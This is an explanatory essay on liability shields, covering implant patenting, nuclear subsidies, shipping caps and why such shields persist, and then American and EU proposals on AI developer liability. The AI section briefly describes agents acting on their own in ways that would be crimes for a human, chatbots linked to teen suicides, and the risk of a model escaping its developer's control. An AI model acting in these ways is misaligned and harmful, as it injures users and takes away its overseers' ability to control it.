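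*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured how this affected research by comparing American patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants because those products had separate problems. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This makes it less likely that the drop happened because patients lost interest in implants. Patenting of the plastics did not fall, even at DuPont.

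In 1998, Congress shielded companies that supplied materials but took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present the recovery as an illustration of the law's effect, not a precise estimate. Patients could still sue the implant maker, but they would get little from a bankrupt one like Vitek.

They also estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits. They do not subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused, so the figure doesn't show that society was worse off overall.

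But in an earlier study, from 2017, Galasso and Luo found that state laws reducing doctors' malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, led to significantly less patenting of medical devices. Viscusi and Moore also found in 1993 that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size. They compared companies in the 1980s, with no sudden change in the law to help isolate the effect of liability, so their study can't establish cause. Companies that develop unfamiliar products may simply spend more on both research and insurance.

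Liability can discourage research or encourage it, because it makes risky products more expensive and safer ones more valuable. A doctor worried about malpractice suits will pay more for a device that prevents surgical mistakes, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent one. If a state caps damages, the doctor has less reason to buy it. But DuPont did not design the jaw implant that used its plastic, so it couldn't make the implant safer by inventing a better plastic, and it could avoid the risk completely by leaving a small market. Liability is therefore more likely to encourage research when the company being sued can reduce the danger and has enough at stake to stay in the market.

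More recently, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) examined lawsuits against leading device companies. Both defendants and other companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where plaintiffs were suing. Their patenting did not slow, and the decline did not spread to other categories. Similarly, Finkelstein found that higher profits on vaccines brought more of them into human trials without a clear increase in patents. Liability may often affect which inventions companies sell more than how much they invent, although implant makers also reduced their patenting when they could no longer count on getting materials.

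### What the nuclear cap is worth

Economists have also tried to estimate how much the Price-Anderson Act subsidizes the nuclear industry by capping what it must pay after an accident. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

GAO's 1975 estimate of the Price-Anderson subsidy was between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor each year, in 2001 dollars, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, discusses an estimate of $2.3 million. The federal Energy Information Administration estimated about $30 million in 1991 dollars, according to Grist. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, calculated the highest of these figures, $60 million a year for the period before 1982.

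These differences matter when a company decides whether to build a reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. An annual subsidy of $2.3 million would be worth 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, too little to affect many decisions. A $60 million subsidy would be worth about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which might determine whether the plant made money.

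The estimates vary so much because they depend on accidents too rare for their frequency to be measured directly. GAO started from the insurance premiums of the time and assumed insurers would refund two-thirds of them after ten years without an accident. Dubin and Rothwell used the premiums for the first $160 million of coverage and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of how likely the worst accident was, then fitted a curve to estimate the probability of accidents between those two levels.

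The shape of such a curve can change the answer greatly. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident costing more than $1 billion, no accident can cost more than $500 billion, and the law caps liability at $10 billion. The table shows the average annual harm above the cap under three assumptions about how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger.

| An accident above $100 billion is rarer than one above $1 billion by a factor of | Expected harm above the cap, per reactor per year |
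|---|---|
| 10 | $3.8 million |
| 100 | $390,000 |
| 10,000 | $9,800 |

The chance of a $1 billion accident is the same under all three assumptions, yet the highest result is almost 400 times the lowest. Premiums for ordinary coverage can't show which assumption is right, because insurers set them for much smaller losses.

Analysts also disagree about how much harm to count after an accident. The damages from Fukushima are already more than five times the current American insurance pool. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, includes cleanup costs and says even the lowest official Japanese estimate is more than 15 times the pool.

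An estimate also requires an assumption about what a company would have paid without the cap. Bankruptcy would have limited that amount, and the act makes other reactor owners contribute, which they would not ordinarily have to do. An estimate that counts all harm above the cap as a subsidy will therefore be too high.

### Did judges shield industry first?

Historians disagree about whether courts shielded American industry before Congress did. In *The Transformation of American Law*, Morton Horwitz argued that judges in the early nineteenth century rewrote the common law to favor commerce and industry over farmers, workers and consumers. Wahl quotes his term for this, "subsidy through legal change", but questions his account.

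In articles published in 1981 and 1988, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz rejected the idea that courts had favored major industries. Peter Karsten later reached a similar conclusion, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students. He found that nineteenth-century plaintiffs in negligence cases had faced no new obstacles to collecting damages.

How much the negligence rule helped industry depends largely on the law before it. If courts had once made people pay for accidents regardless of fault, then requiring proof of negligence reduced what a railroad or factory owed. Schwartz argued that courts had required fault long before the Industrial Revolution, so industry had gained little from the rule. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, a later assessment, concludes that he read most of the record correctly but overestimated the strength of the fault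 requirement. The rule may therefore still have subsidized industry, though by less than Horwitz described, and even a large subsidy would not prove that American industry needed it.

### Would the industry have grown anyway?

None of these studies measures whether an industry would have grown without its shield. Economists could compare DTP with DT, or an old plane with a slightly newer one, because the law or the lawsuits treated them differently. When a shield covers a whole industry, there is no similar unshielded group to compare. Legislatures also don't choose industries at random. If they protect one that investors already find promising, people may attribute growth to the shield that would have happened anyway, while a useful shield may appear to have failed if the industry was already in trouble, as small aircraft makers were.

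The products in the best studies also came from established industries. Companies had been selling pertussis vaccines since 1914, and DuPont was already a very large company when patients sued it over jaw implants. Lawsuits can push such companies out of a market, but a liability cap may matter much less to a start-up with few assets to lose, as Shavell's model predicts.

No one has compared victims' total losses under these shields with everyone else's gains. For prescription drugs, which have been studied more than most products, Garber (2013), in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the benefits of liability exceeded its costs.

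The histories of airlines and nuclear power are rougher evidence. Domestic American airlines grew without the Warsaw Convention's cap on liability. American utilities stopped ordering reactors for decades, even though Congress kept renewing the Price-Anderson Act's shield for new ones. The act may have helped start the industry, but it was not enough to make new reactors worth building.

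## What makes a shield last, and what ends one?

Congress kept renewing the nuclear shield through decades when nobody ordered a reactor, so a shield can last without doing much for its industry. Economists and lawyers have offered several explanations for this persistence, most of them from the study of tariffs, taxi licenses and similar privileges. Some fit liability better than others.

### Few winners, scattered losers

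In his encyclopedia entry *collective action*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) summarized his theory that when a group lobbies successfully, every member benefits, including those who contributed nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. If one of ten identical firms lobbies alone, it keeps a tenth of what it wins for the group, whereas one person in a group of a million keeps a millionth.

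Suppose a liability cap saves ten firms a total of $100 million a year and costs a million people an average of $100 each in compensation they might have received. The totals are equal, but each firm gains $10 million and can easily afford a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would travel to the capital over $100. Accident victims are even harder to organize than the consumers Olson had in mind. A tariff on sugar raises the price buyers pay every week, but people who drive across a bridge don't expect a ship to knock it down, so they have little reason to organize beforehand.

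Larger groups can still organize if they offer something to members only. Olson calls this a selective incentive and gives insurance as one example. Many farm organizations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates of associated cooperatives and insurance companies. Shipowners have a close equivalent in their protection and indemnity clubs, the mutual insurers that cover most of their liability. The clubs' joint body is an observer at meetings of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for the tonnage treaties. Gaskell (2022), a maritime lawyer who attended the IMO's legal negotiations over some fifteen years, writes in *LLMC 1996* that they are often about whether the clubs will pay, and that hardly anybody there speaks up for people killed or injured at sea.

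Olson also argues that when one member of a group has far more at stake than the rest, it will lobby even if the others contribute nothing. The launch indemnity fits this pattern, since SpaceX carries out most American launches.

The airline cap is harder for him to explain. International airlines were also few and well organized, yet they lost their cap while shipowners kept theirs. The theory explains why an industry can defend a shield, but it doesn't explain why an industry would stop wanting to defend one.

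### Owners who paid for the shield

Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, argued that programs meant to help an industry often seem not to help it because the gains go to whoever owns the businesses when the program starts. Later owners pay a price that already includes the benefit, so they earn only normal profits, but they would lose heavily if the program ended.

Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year before accident claims, which it expects to cost $5 million a year. Investors want a 5 percent return, so they value its $15 million profit at $300 million. The legislature then caps liability, which cuts expected claims to $1 million. Profit rises to $19 million and the firm's value to $380 million.

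The founder sells at that price and keeps the $80 million gain. The buyer earns $19 million a year on $380 million, the same 5 percent it could have earned elsewhere. If the legislature repeals the cap, the firm is worth $300 million again and the buyer loses $80 million. A buyer that had borrowed $300 million of the price would lose its whole investment. The buyer will fight repeal, and it can truthfully say that it never profited from the shield. Repeal would be worth just as much to future victims, who would collect another $4 million a year, but they don't yet know that they will be victims.

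If the legislature announced repeal ten years ahead, the buyer would lose about $49 million instead of $80 million. Adam Smith wanted governments to remove tariffs this way, "slowly, gradually, and after a very long warning" (AdamSmithWorks, *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock*, 2023). In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004), Kay was less hopeful about phasing out New York's taxi licenses, because nobody would want to buy an asset that was certain to lose value.

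New York limited the number of taxi licenses, so each became valuable, but anyone who buys a ship gets the shipping liability cap with it. Competition should therefore pass much of the saving on to customers instead of leaving it in the price of ships. The trap can still apply to people who have already invested. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, gave the example of South Carolina's state university, whose first students gained from a scarce degree. More students came until the advantage disappeared, but closing the university would still have hurt those enrolled. Dive-boat operators were in a similar position when Congress removed their cap in 2022. Stevenson reports that one operator in West Palm Beach, Florida, said coverage for its store and vessel went up by $160,000.

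The technology industry has used Tullock's reasoning, without naming him, to defend Section 230. *Investors Would Lose At Least $1.3 Trillion if Congress Repeals Section 230* (2024), an announcement from CCIA, a trade association for internet companies, projected that repeal would cut the S&P 500 by 2.9 percent and cost retirement savers at least $9,000 each. It also forecast more than 655,000 extra lawsuits a year, with legal fees of about $65.6 billion. At a 5 percent discount rate, paying those fees every year forever would cost about $1.3 trillion, the same as the projected loss to investors, which suggests that the loss estimate depends heavily on the lawsuit forecast. The announcement does not subtract the damages that people would collect.

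Tullock's trap explains less about nuclear power, because Congress kept extending the shield even though letting it expire would have taken nothing from the owners of existing reactors.

A government can also escape the trap, as the United States did with trucking. From 1940 to 1980, a new trucking company usually had to buy an existing firm's rights to carry goods between states, and by the 1970s those rights sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Thomas Gale Moore's Econlib article on deregulation reports that the rights lost almost all their value after Congress opened the industry in 1980, over strong opposition from the truckers' association and the drivers' union. Moore gives most of the credit to regulators appointed by Presidents Ford and Carter. They were going to deregulate the industry even if Congress didn't, so truckers could no longer keep their privilege by blocking a bill.

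### Insurance arranged around the cap

Shipowners and insurers also plan around a liability cap, and treaty negotiators then base the cap on what insurers can cover. Gaskell reports that at the 1976 negotiations, most delegates started from the view that the cap should be the largest sum insurable at reasonable cost. They disagreed about what was reasonable, partly because some wanted to keep their own shipowners' costs low. Basing the cap on insurability can become circular, because insurers have little reason to develop more coverage than owners are liable for, and the lack of coverage then becomes a reason not to raise the cap.

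Insurance capacity can be a real constraint, though. Buglass's 1979 article *Limitation of Liability from a Marine Insurance Viewpoint* says that when Congress set a $14 million limit for oil spills in 1970, people described it as the most the London market could cover. Adjusted for inflation, the *Dali*'s owner and manager have paid roughly twenty times that amount for one bridge and channel. Gaskell acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell how much cover insurers could offer at any given time, but he does not think the clubs are raising false alarms about the cost of removing wrecks.

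He also points out that the United States, China, Panama and Italy never joined the main shipping convention, and marine insurance did not collapse. All four have caps of their own, so their experience shows that insurers can adapt to different caps, but not that they could do without one.

### Governments that have to move together

If a shield is part of a treaty, a country may be unable to raise the liability limit on its own without leaving the treaty. Governments that want a change must persuade others, while an industry needs only enough allies to block agreement. The Warsaw Convention's drafters faced this problem for decades.

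Shipowners also have a reason to avoid renegotiating their liability limits. Gaskell expects crewless ships to require changes to the shipping convention soon, for example to settle whether a remote operator counts as part of the crew. He also expects strong pressure at the IMO to keep those changes narrow, because reopening the text could bring demands for higher limits.

But a government that dislikes the limits can withdraw from the treaty and set higher ones in national law, as Gaskell suggests Australia could do. The United States has always been free to set higher limits, yet Congress has kept the 1851 formula.

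### Courts that widen or resent a shield

Judges made two of the American shields considerably stronger. The *Zeran* ruling extended Section 230 to companies that knew about a harmful post, and *Bruesewitz* protected vaccine makers from claims that their vaccines were defectively designed. Once a court has read a statute broadly, the stronger shield lasts unless critics can get Congress to pass a new law.

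By contrast, Steel describes American judges in the second half of the twentieth century as uniformly hostile to the shipping cap. A federal appeals court wrote in 1977 that the 1851 Act had needed an overhaul for seventy-five years, and in 1989 another asked Congress to reconsider it. Congress kept the Act, so a shield can last without support from the courts.

Courts matter more to how much a shield covers than to whether it lasts. In 2005, Congress gave gun makers and dealers broad immunity from civil lawsuits. Levin and Lytton argue in *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity* that courts have misread the law and that it still allows suits based on statutes. If Levin and Lytton are right, state legislatures could create new grounds for suing the industry without Congress changing the law.

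### New reasons for an old rule

In *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture of *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described how a rule can outlive the need that produced it. He wrote that people forget the original reason, think of a policy that seems to explain the rule, and then reshape the rule to fit that policy. The shipping cap was one of his examples. Congress had justified the 1851 Act by saying that a merchant, much like a shareholder, should risk only what he put into a venture. Holmes compared the cap with ancient laws that made an owner hand over the slave or animal that had caused an injury, so that the victim could take revenge.

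The cap has since acquired other justifications. English judges now say it promotes international trade. Lord Denning, quoted in *British Concepts of Limitation of Liability*, thought it had "its origin in history and its justification in convenience". Scholars still disagree about whether these justifications are enough. Gauci (1995), in *Limitation of liability in maritime law*, found no justification for the system, while Tzima and Morgan, in *Justifying Global Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims*, argue that it is still useful. In the United States, *Sailing on Troubled Waters* describes the cap as little more than a subsidy to foreign-flagged ships, nearly the opposite of what Congress intended in 1851.

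The case for the nuclear shield has shifted less than its critics suggest. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) says the Price-Anderson Act was meant to support a new industry, not to be a permanent subsidy. Supporters now talk more about victims. The American Nuclear Society, an association of nuclear professionals, emphasizes that the act makes money readily available and lets a single federal court handle the claims. But guaranteeing money for victims was already one of Congress's original reasons for the act in 1957.

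A new justification may also support only part of the old law. For example, a legislature could require a large pool of insurance and send all claims to one court without capping total liability. Defenders can answer that reactor owners agreed to pay for each other's accidents in return for a cap. That is a reasonable argument for some cap, but it doesn't establish how high the cap should be.

### What narrows a shield, and what ends it

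Disasters have led to most of the cuts to the American cap on shipping liability. They help overcome the problem Olson described by turning a scattered public into a small group of identifiable families with lawyers and a reason to work together. The cuts have usually been narrow, and those that followed the *Morro Castle*, *Exxon Valdez* and *Conception* disasters each covered only certain claims or vessels.

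A disaster may also fail to change the law. Gaskell puts the *Titanic*'s American limitation fund at $97,772 plus interest, and estimates that British law would have required about $2.7 million. Congress did not change the formula for these funds until the *Morro Castle* burned twenty-two years later. That ship's owners had collected $2.1 million from their insurers but had to provide only $20,000 for claims. After the Baltimore bridge collapse, a large settlement may have reduced the pressure to change the law.

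A powerful government can do more to end a shield than a disaster can, if it is ready to leave the treaty that created it. In its 1965 notice of withdrawal from the Warsaw Convention, the United States gave the low liability limits as its only reason, according to the text quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of Sept. 1, 1983* (1985). Like the trucking regulators, the United States had changed what would happen without an agreement, so airlines could no longer protect the old cap by waiting.

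Insurers can make a shield unnecessary by covering the whole risk at a price the industry can afford. Such coverage helped end the airlines' protection against claims from terrorism, and cheap coverage made it easier for them to give up the passenger cap. Shipowners can also buy a lot of insurance, but they have kept their cap because it still lowers their premiums.

Some firms stop needing protection. Software companies no longer needed the Y2K Act once the date had passed. The airlines had come to believe that their liability cap caused long lawsuits and inconsistent rules. By June 1998, 105 of them had signed the agreement to waive it, according to *Senate Executive Report 105-20*.

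A shield is easier to change when there is a replacement scheme, because firms and victims can see what they will get instead. Over the past half century, governments at the IMO have written separate treaties for oil pollution and several other kinds of shipping claim. These treaties require owners to carry insurance and let victims claim directly from the insurer, though they usually keep a cap. The Montreal Convention went further by removing the cap on death and injury claims. Section 230's critics have not agreed on a replacement, which is one reason the immunity remains.

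### Fourteen shields compared

The ages below run to 2026, or to the end of the shield.

| Shield | Stated purpose | Form | Built-in end | Age in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British shipping (1733) | More ships and investors | Liability cap | None | 293 | In force under a treaty, and very hard to break |
| American shipping (1851) | Capital for American ships | Liability cap | None | 175 | In force, with several exceptions |
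| Airline passengers (1929) | Uniform rules and capital for a new industry | Liability cap | None | About 70 | Ended on most international flights |
| Nuclear power (1957) | Private investment and money for victims | Liability cap, with an indemnity and later an industry pool | Yes, for new reactors | 69 | Extended to 2065 |
| European product makers (1985) | Balance between innovation and consumer protection | Defense for undiscoverable defects | Review clause only | 41 | Kept in the 2024 directive |
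| Childhood vaccines (1986) | Stable supply and compensation | No-fault compensation fund and partial immunity | None | 40 | In force, and broader since 2011 |
| Space launch (1988) | Support for commercial launches | Indemnity | Yes | 38 | Extended ten times, now to 2028 |
| Small aircraft (1994) | Revival of a declining industry | Time limit on suits | None | 32 | In force |
| Online services (1996) | Moderation and growth of the internet | Immunity | None | 30 | In force, with a sex-trafficking exception and new limits from some courts |
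| Implant materials (1998) | Continued supply to device makers | Immunity | None | 28 | In force |
| Y2K failures (1999) | Protection from a feared wave of lawsuits | Notice rules and limits on damages | Yes | 3 | Lapsed |
| Airlines hit by terrorism (2001) | Protection after September 11 | Liability cap | Yes | 13 | Lapsed |
| Emergency medicines (2005) | Fast supply in a health emergency | Immunity and a limited fund | Only for each declaration | 21 | In force |
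| State COVID-19 laws (2020) | Protection for businesses and health care | Mostly immunity | Often | 1 to 3 where they ended | Many lapsed, and New York repealed one early |

Olson's explanation fits about eleven of the fourteen shields. In nine of the ten that survive, a fairly small or well-organized group gets most of the benefit. The exception is the European defense, which covers manufacturers of every kind. The Y2K and COVID-19 laws, which did not last, also fit the explanation because their benefits were spread thinly over many businesses. The explanation fails for both airline shields.

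Shields also tend to last when the law keeps them in force unless someone acts to end them, and this rule fits the cases equally well. Of the nine shields whose law had no expiry date, eight are still in force, compared with two of the five whose law had one. This doesn't prove that expiry dates end shields, because legislatures are more likely to set them when they expect the need for a shield to be temporary.

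The other explanations cover fewer cases. Only the British shipping, airline and European shields required many governments to act together. Courts greatly strengthened the vaccine and internet shields, but not most of the others. Tullock's trap may be more common than it looks, since nobody seems to have measured how much more buyers paid for a firm because it had a shield.

Protected firms generally had little left to defend by the time a shield ended, as with both airline caps and the Y2K Act. The clearest exception is New York's early repeal of its COVID-19 immunity, which followed a public outcry. Public anger has more often led lawmakers to remove only part of a shield, as with dive boats and websites that promote prostitution.

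### How far to trust the comparison

The table has only fourteen cases, and they are included because people still write about them. Shields that expired quietly attract less attention, so the table probably exaggerates how often shields last. Grey cites a list of thirteen federal laws that shield businesses or individuals, and only five of them are in the table. The rest include protections for people who donate food or volunteer for charities. Laws like these may last because almost nobody objects to them, not because of lobbying or asset prices.

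Some surviving shields may still end. Section 230 is now thirty years old, and at that age the airline cap had nearly four decades left before the airlines waived it.

A liability shield can remain in force whether or not its rationale still holds. Reactor owners still cannot buy enough insurance for the worst accidents, but shipping investors no longer need a liability cap to protect their personal fortunes. Both industries keep their shields, so only evidence about the industry itself can show whether the reason for a shield remains.

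## What protection from lawsuits has been proposed for AI developers?

American AI developers have no liability shield of their own. Someone hurt by an AI system can sue the company that built it under the same state injury law that covers cars and ladders. Since 2025, legislators, companies and advocacy groups have proposed restricting these lawsuits, and others have proposed making them easier to win. Several other proposals would protect developers mainly from regulators and still let victims sue.

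### Ordinary law and its gaps

A victim can argue that the developer was negligent. A product liability claim may be easier because it can succeed without proof of carelessness, but only if the court accepts that an AI system is a product. Courts developed product liability rules mostly for physical goods. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety laws, complains that developers use the uncertainty to argue that state product liability law doesn't apply to them. It says they also routinely use contracts to shift responsibility to the smaller companies that build on their models.

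The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and in 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes this as one of several recent rulings that have started to treat AI systems as products. Character.AI had based its defense on the First Amendment, not on Section 230, which gives websites immunity for other people's posts. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court ruled on the claim. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

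Developers have also won lawsuits. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a libel suit by a radio host, Mark Walters. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement, but it had also warned that it could make mistakes, and the journalist had not believed the story.

Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes, because the company that builds a chatbot arguably helps create every sentence it produces. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, have both said that it should not protect chatbot output. A developer has a better argument for protection when its system mostly repeats someone else's words, such as when it quotes a restaurant review in a summary.

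The law is even less settled for AI agents, which act on a computer as well as write text. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts told Bloomberg the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The experts also could not say whether a court would blame the model's developer or the business running the agent. One of them, the Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Such a gap protects a developer as effectively as a statute would.

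The Trump administration nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That position is hard to reconcile with immunity from victims' claims, and it depends on courts filling the gaps that Weil describes.

### Europe's new rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage or the loss of personal data. The directive keeps the development-risks defense, which protects manufacturers when a defect was undiscoverable. It does not cover purely financial losses or free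 open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If a company ignores a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. The 1985 directive let member countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products, at no less than 70 million European currency units, the forerunner of the euro. The new directive drops that option while bringing AI under the law.

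### A safe harbor for professional tools

The broadest federal immunity proposed in a bill covers AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025 as S. 2081, or the RISE Act. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would protect a developer from civil liability for a product's "errors" when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. Its stated purpose is to remove uncertainty that slows the use of AI in professional work and to make developers disclose more.

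To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and the model specification before releasing the product. The model card describes the training data, the tests, the intended uses and the known limits. The specification includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals how the product is known to fail and what it is suitable for.

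The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and victims can still sue under state law for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside professional use. A developer must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product can fail. Missing that deadline can end its protection, but only if the lack of an update causes harm after the deadline. If a company learns on June 1 that its tool misreads a dosage chart, for example, it has until July 1 to update the documents. It would normally keep its immunity for patients harmed before then, unless a court found the delay reckless.

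The RISE Act would still give developers immunity for ordinary carelessness. Its definition of an error includes output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, which is what a negligence suit would be about. American courts already let drug makers satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, but that rule generally does not excuse a badly designed drug. The bill would go further by protecting the developer of a badly designed AI tool, as long as the developer disclosed the tool's known weaknesses.

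A client could still sue the professional, which works if the professional was careless and can pay. If a doctor relied on the tool as any competent doctor would, the patient may have no one to sue. The text also doesn't limit the immunity to claims by clients. If an engineer's AI tool overlooks a fault in a footbridge and the collapse causes $10 million of injuries, the people on the bridge could not collect from the developer. If the engineer had $2 million of insurance and little else, the injured people would bear the other $8 million.

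The bill has no sunset clause and requires neither insurance nor a compensation fund. It was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

### Immunity for catastrophes only

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, filed by Senator Bill Cunningham on February 4, 2026, would protect AI developers from liability only when the harm is very large. According to the official synopsis, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026), the developer of a "frontier" model, one of the most advanced, would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. A developer would also meet these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

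Under the state bill described in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), a critical harm is an event such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, or someone using the model to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model counts as frontier if its developer spent more than $100 million on computing power to build it.

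Unlike under a usual liability cap, the developer would owe full damages for a small accident and nothing for a large one. If its carelessness seriously injured 99 people with average losses of $2 million, it could owe $198 million. If it injured one more person, it would owe nothing. The synopsis mentions no insurance, government indemnity or fund that would pay the victims instead.

The conditions also give a developer only a modest reason to take care. The developer must publish a protocol, but the immunity, as summarized, depends on the developer not being reckless, so a developer that carelessly breached its protocol might still be immune.

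OpenAI supports the bill. Its spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said that approaches like it reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Another representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. Inconsistency among states is a good argument for uniform safety rules, but a weaker one for denying claims to people hurt in a catastrophe.

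SB 3444 would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. This is a kind of sunset clause, but it depends on whether Congress or an agency regulates AI, not on whether developers still need protection. The bill went to the state Senate's Assignments Committee on the day Cunningham filed it. By October, Illinois had a different frontier AI law, SB 315.

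### Private certifiers

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers some protection from lawsuits if their models passed an outside inspection. The state attorney general would license private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each would set its own safety standards and certify the models that met them. If a model was certified when the harm occurred, its developer would have a defense against suits over personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate's Appropriations Committee in May 2025.

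Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, published a related plan that spring. Developers could choose to seek certification from private bodies that the government authorized and supervised. Certified developers would be protected from suits over customers' misuse of their models. This would help a developer whose model a criminal used to write a computer virus. It might not cover a chatbot that encouraged a user to harm himself, because the complaint would be about the product's own behavior.

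Certifiers that developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made this objection to the evaluators proposed in a 2026 Anthropic draft, predicting that they would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. SB 813 would give certifiers more reason to be lenient, because a certificate would also help a developer in court. But the attorney general could refuse or revoke a certifier's license under SB 813, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would only have to register.

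Ball later wrote a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), that would still let people sue AI developers who injure them. One of its stated aims is to "clarify and reinforce the common law", the judge-made law behind most injury suits. For three years, it would stop states from passing AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. In *Be It Enacted*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball explains that existing general laws would still apply to AI and that the ban on new state laws would end automatically.

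### What preemption would and would not block

A federal bill that overrides state AI laws could also block lawsuits, depending on its wording. The House's 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. PYMNTS, a business news site, quotes language that covered "legal impediments" on the design, performance, liability and documentation of AI systems. It notes that the RISE Act was narrower, because it protected developers only when professionals used their products, and only under certain conditions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

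The 2026 proposals focus more on safety regulation. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main subjects were transparency, audits and federal preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The preemption would have lasted three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would override state laws written for frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but leave child safety and some other laws in place (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

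Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws. The federal government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

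*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its risk threshold does not absolve companies of liability. On this account, people hurt by a model could still sue Anthropic for damages, and the draft would mainly give protection from regulators.

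But the two kinds of protection partly overlap. If a state law requires developers to test models or report accidents, a victim can use the test results as evidence and cite a violation as proof of carelessness. If Congress overrides that law, the victim may have to find other evidence and argue what reasonable care requires without the state standard, unless the federal rules supply a substitute. The promise to preserve common law may also not cover new rights to sue that state legislatures create by statute.

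Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks it would probably make a court order to suspend a model harder to get. If state courts lost this power, a person who feared a disaster could sue for damages afterward but could not ask a state court to prevent it.

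After the criticism, Cimino said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft still fell short of the strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should come with any preemption.

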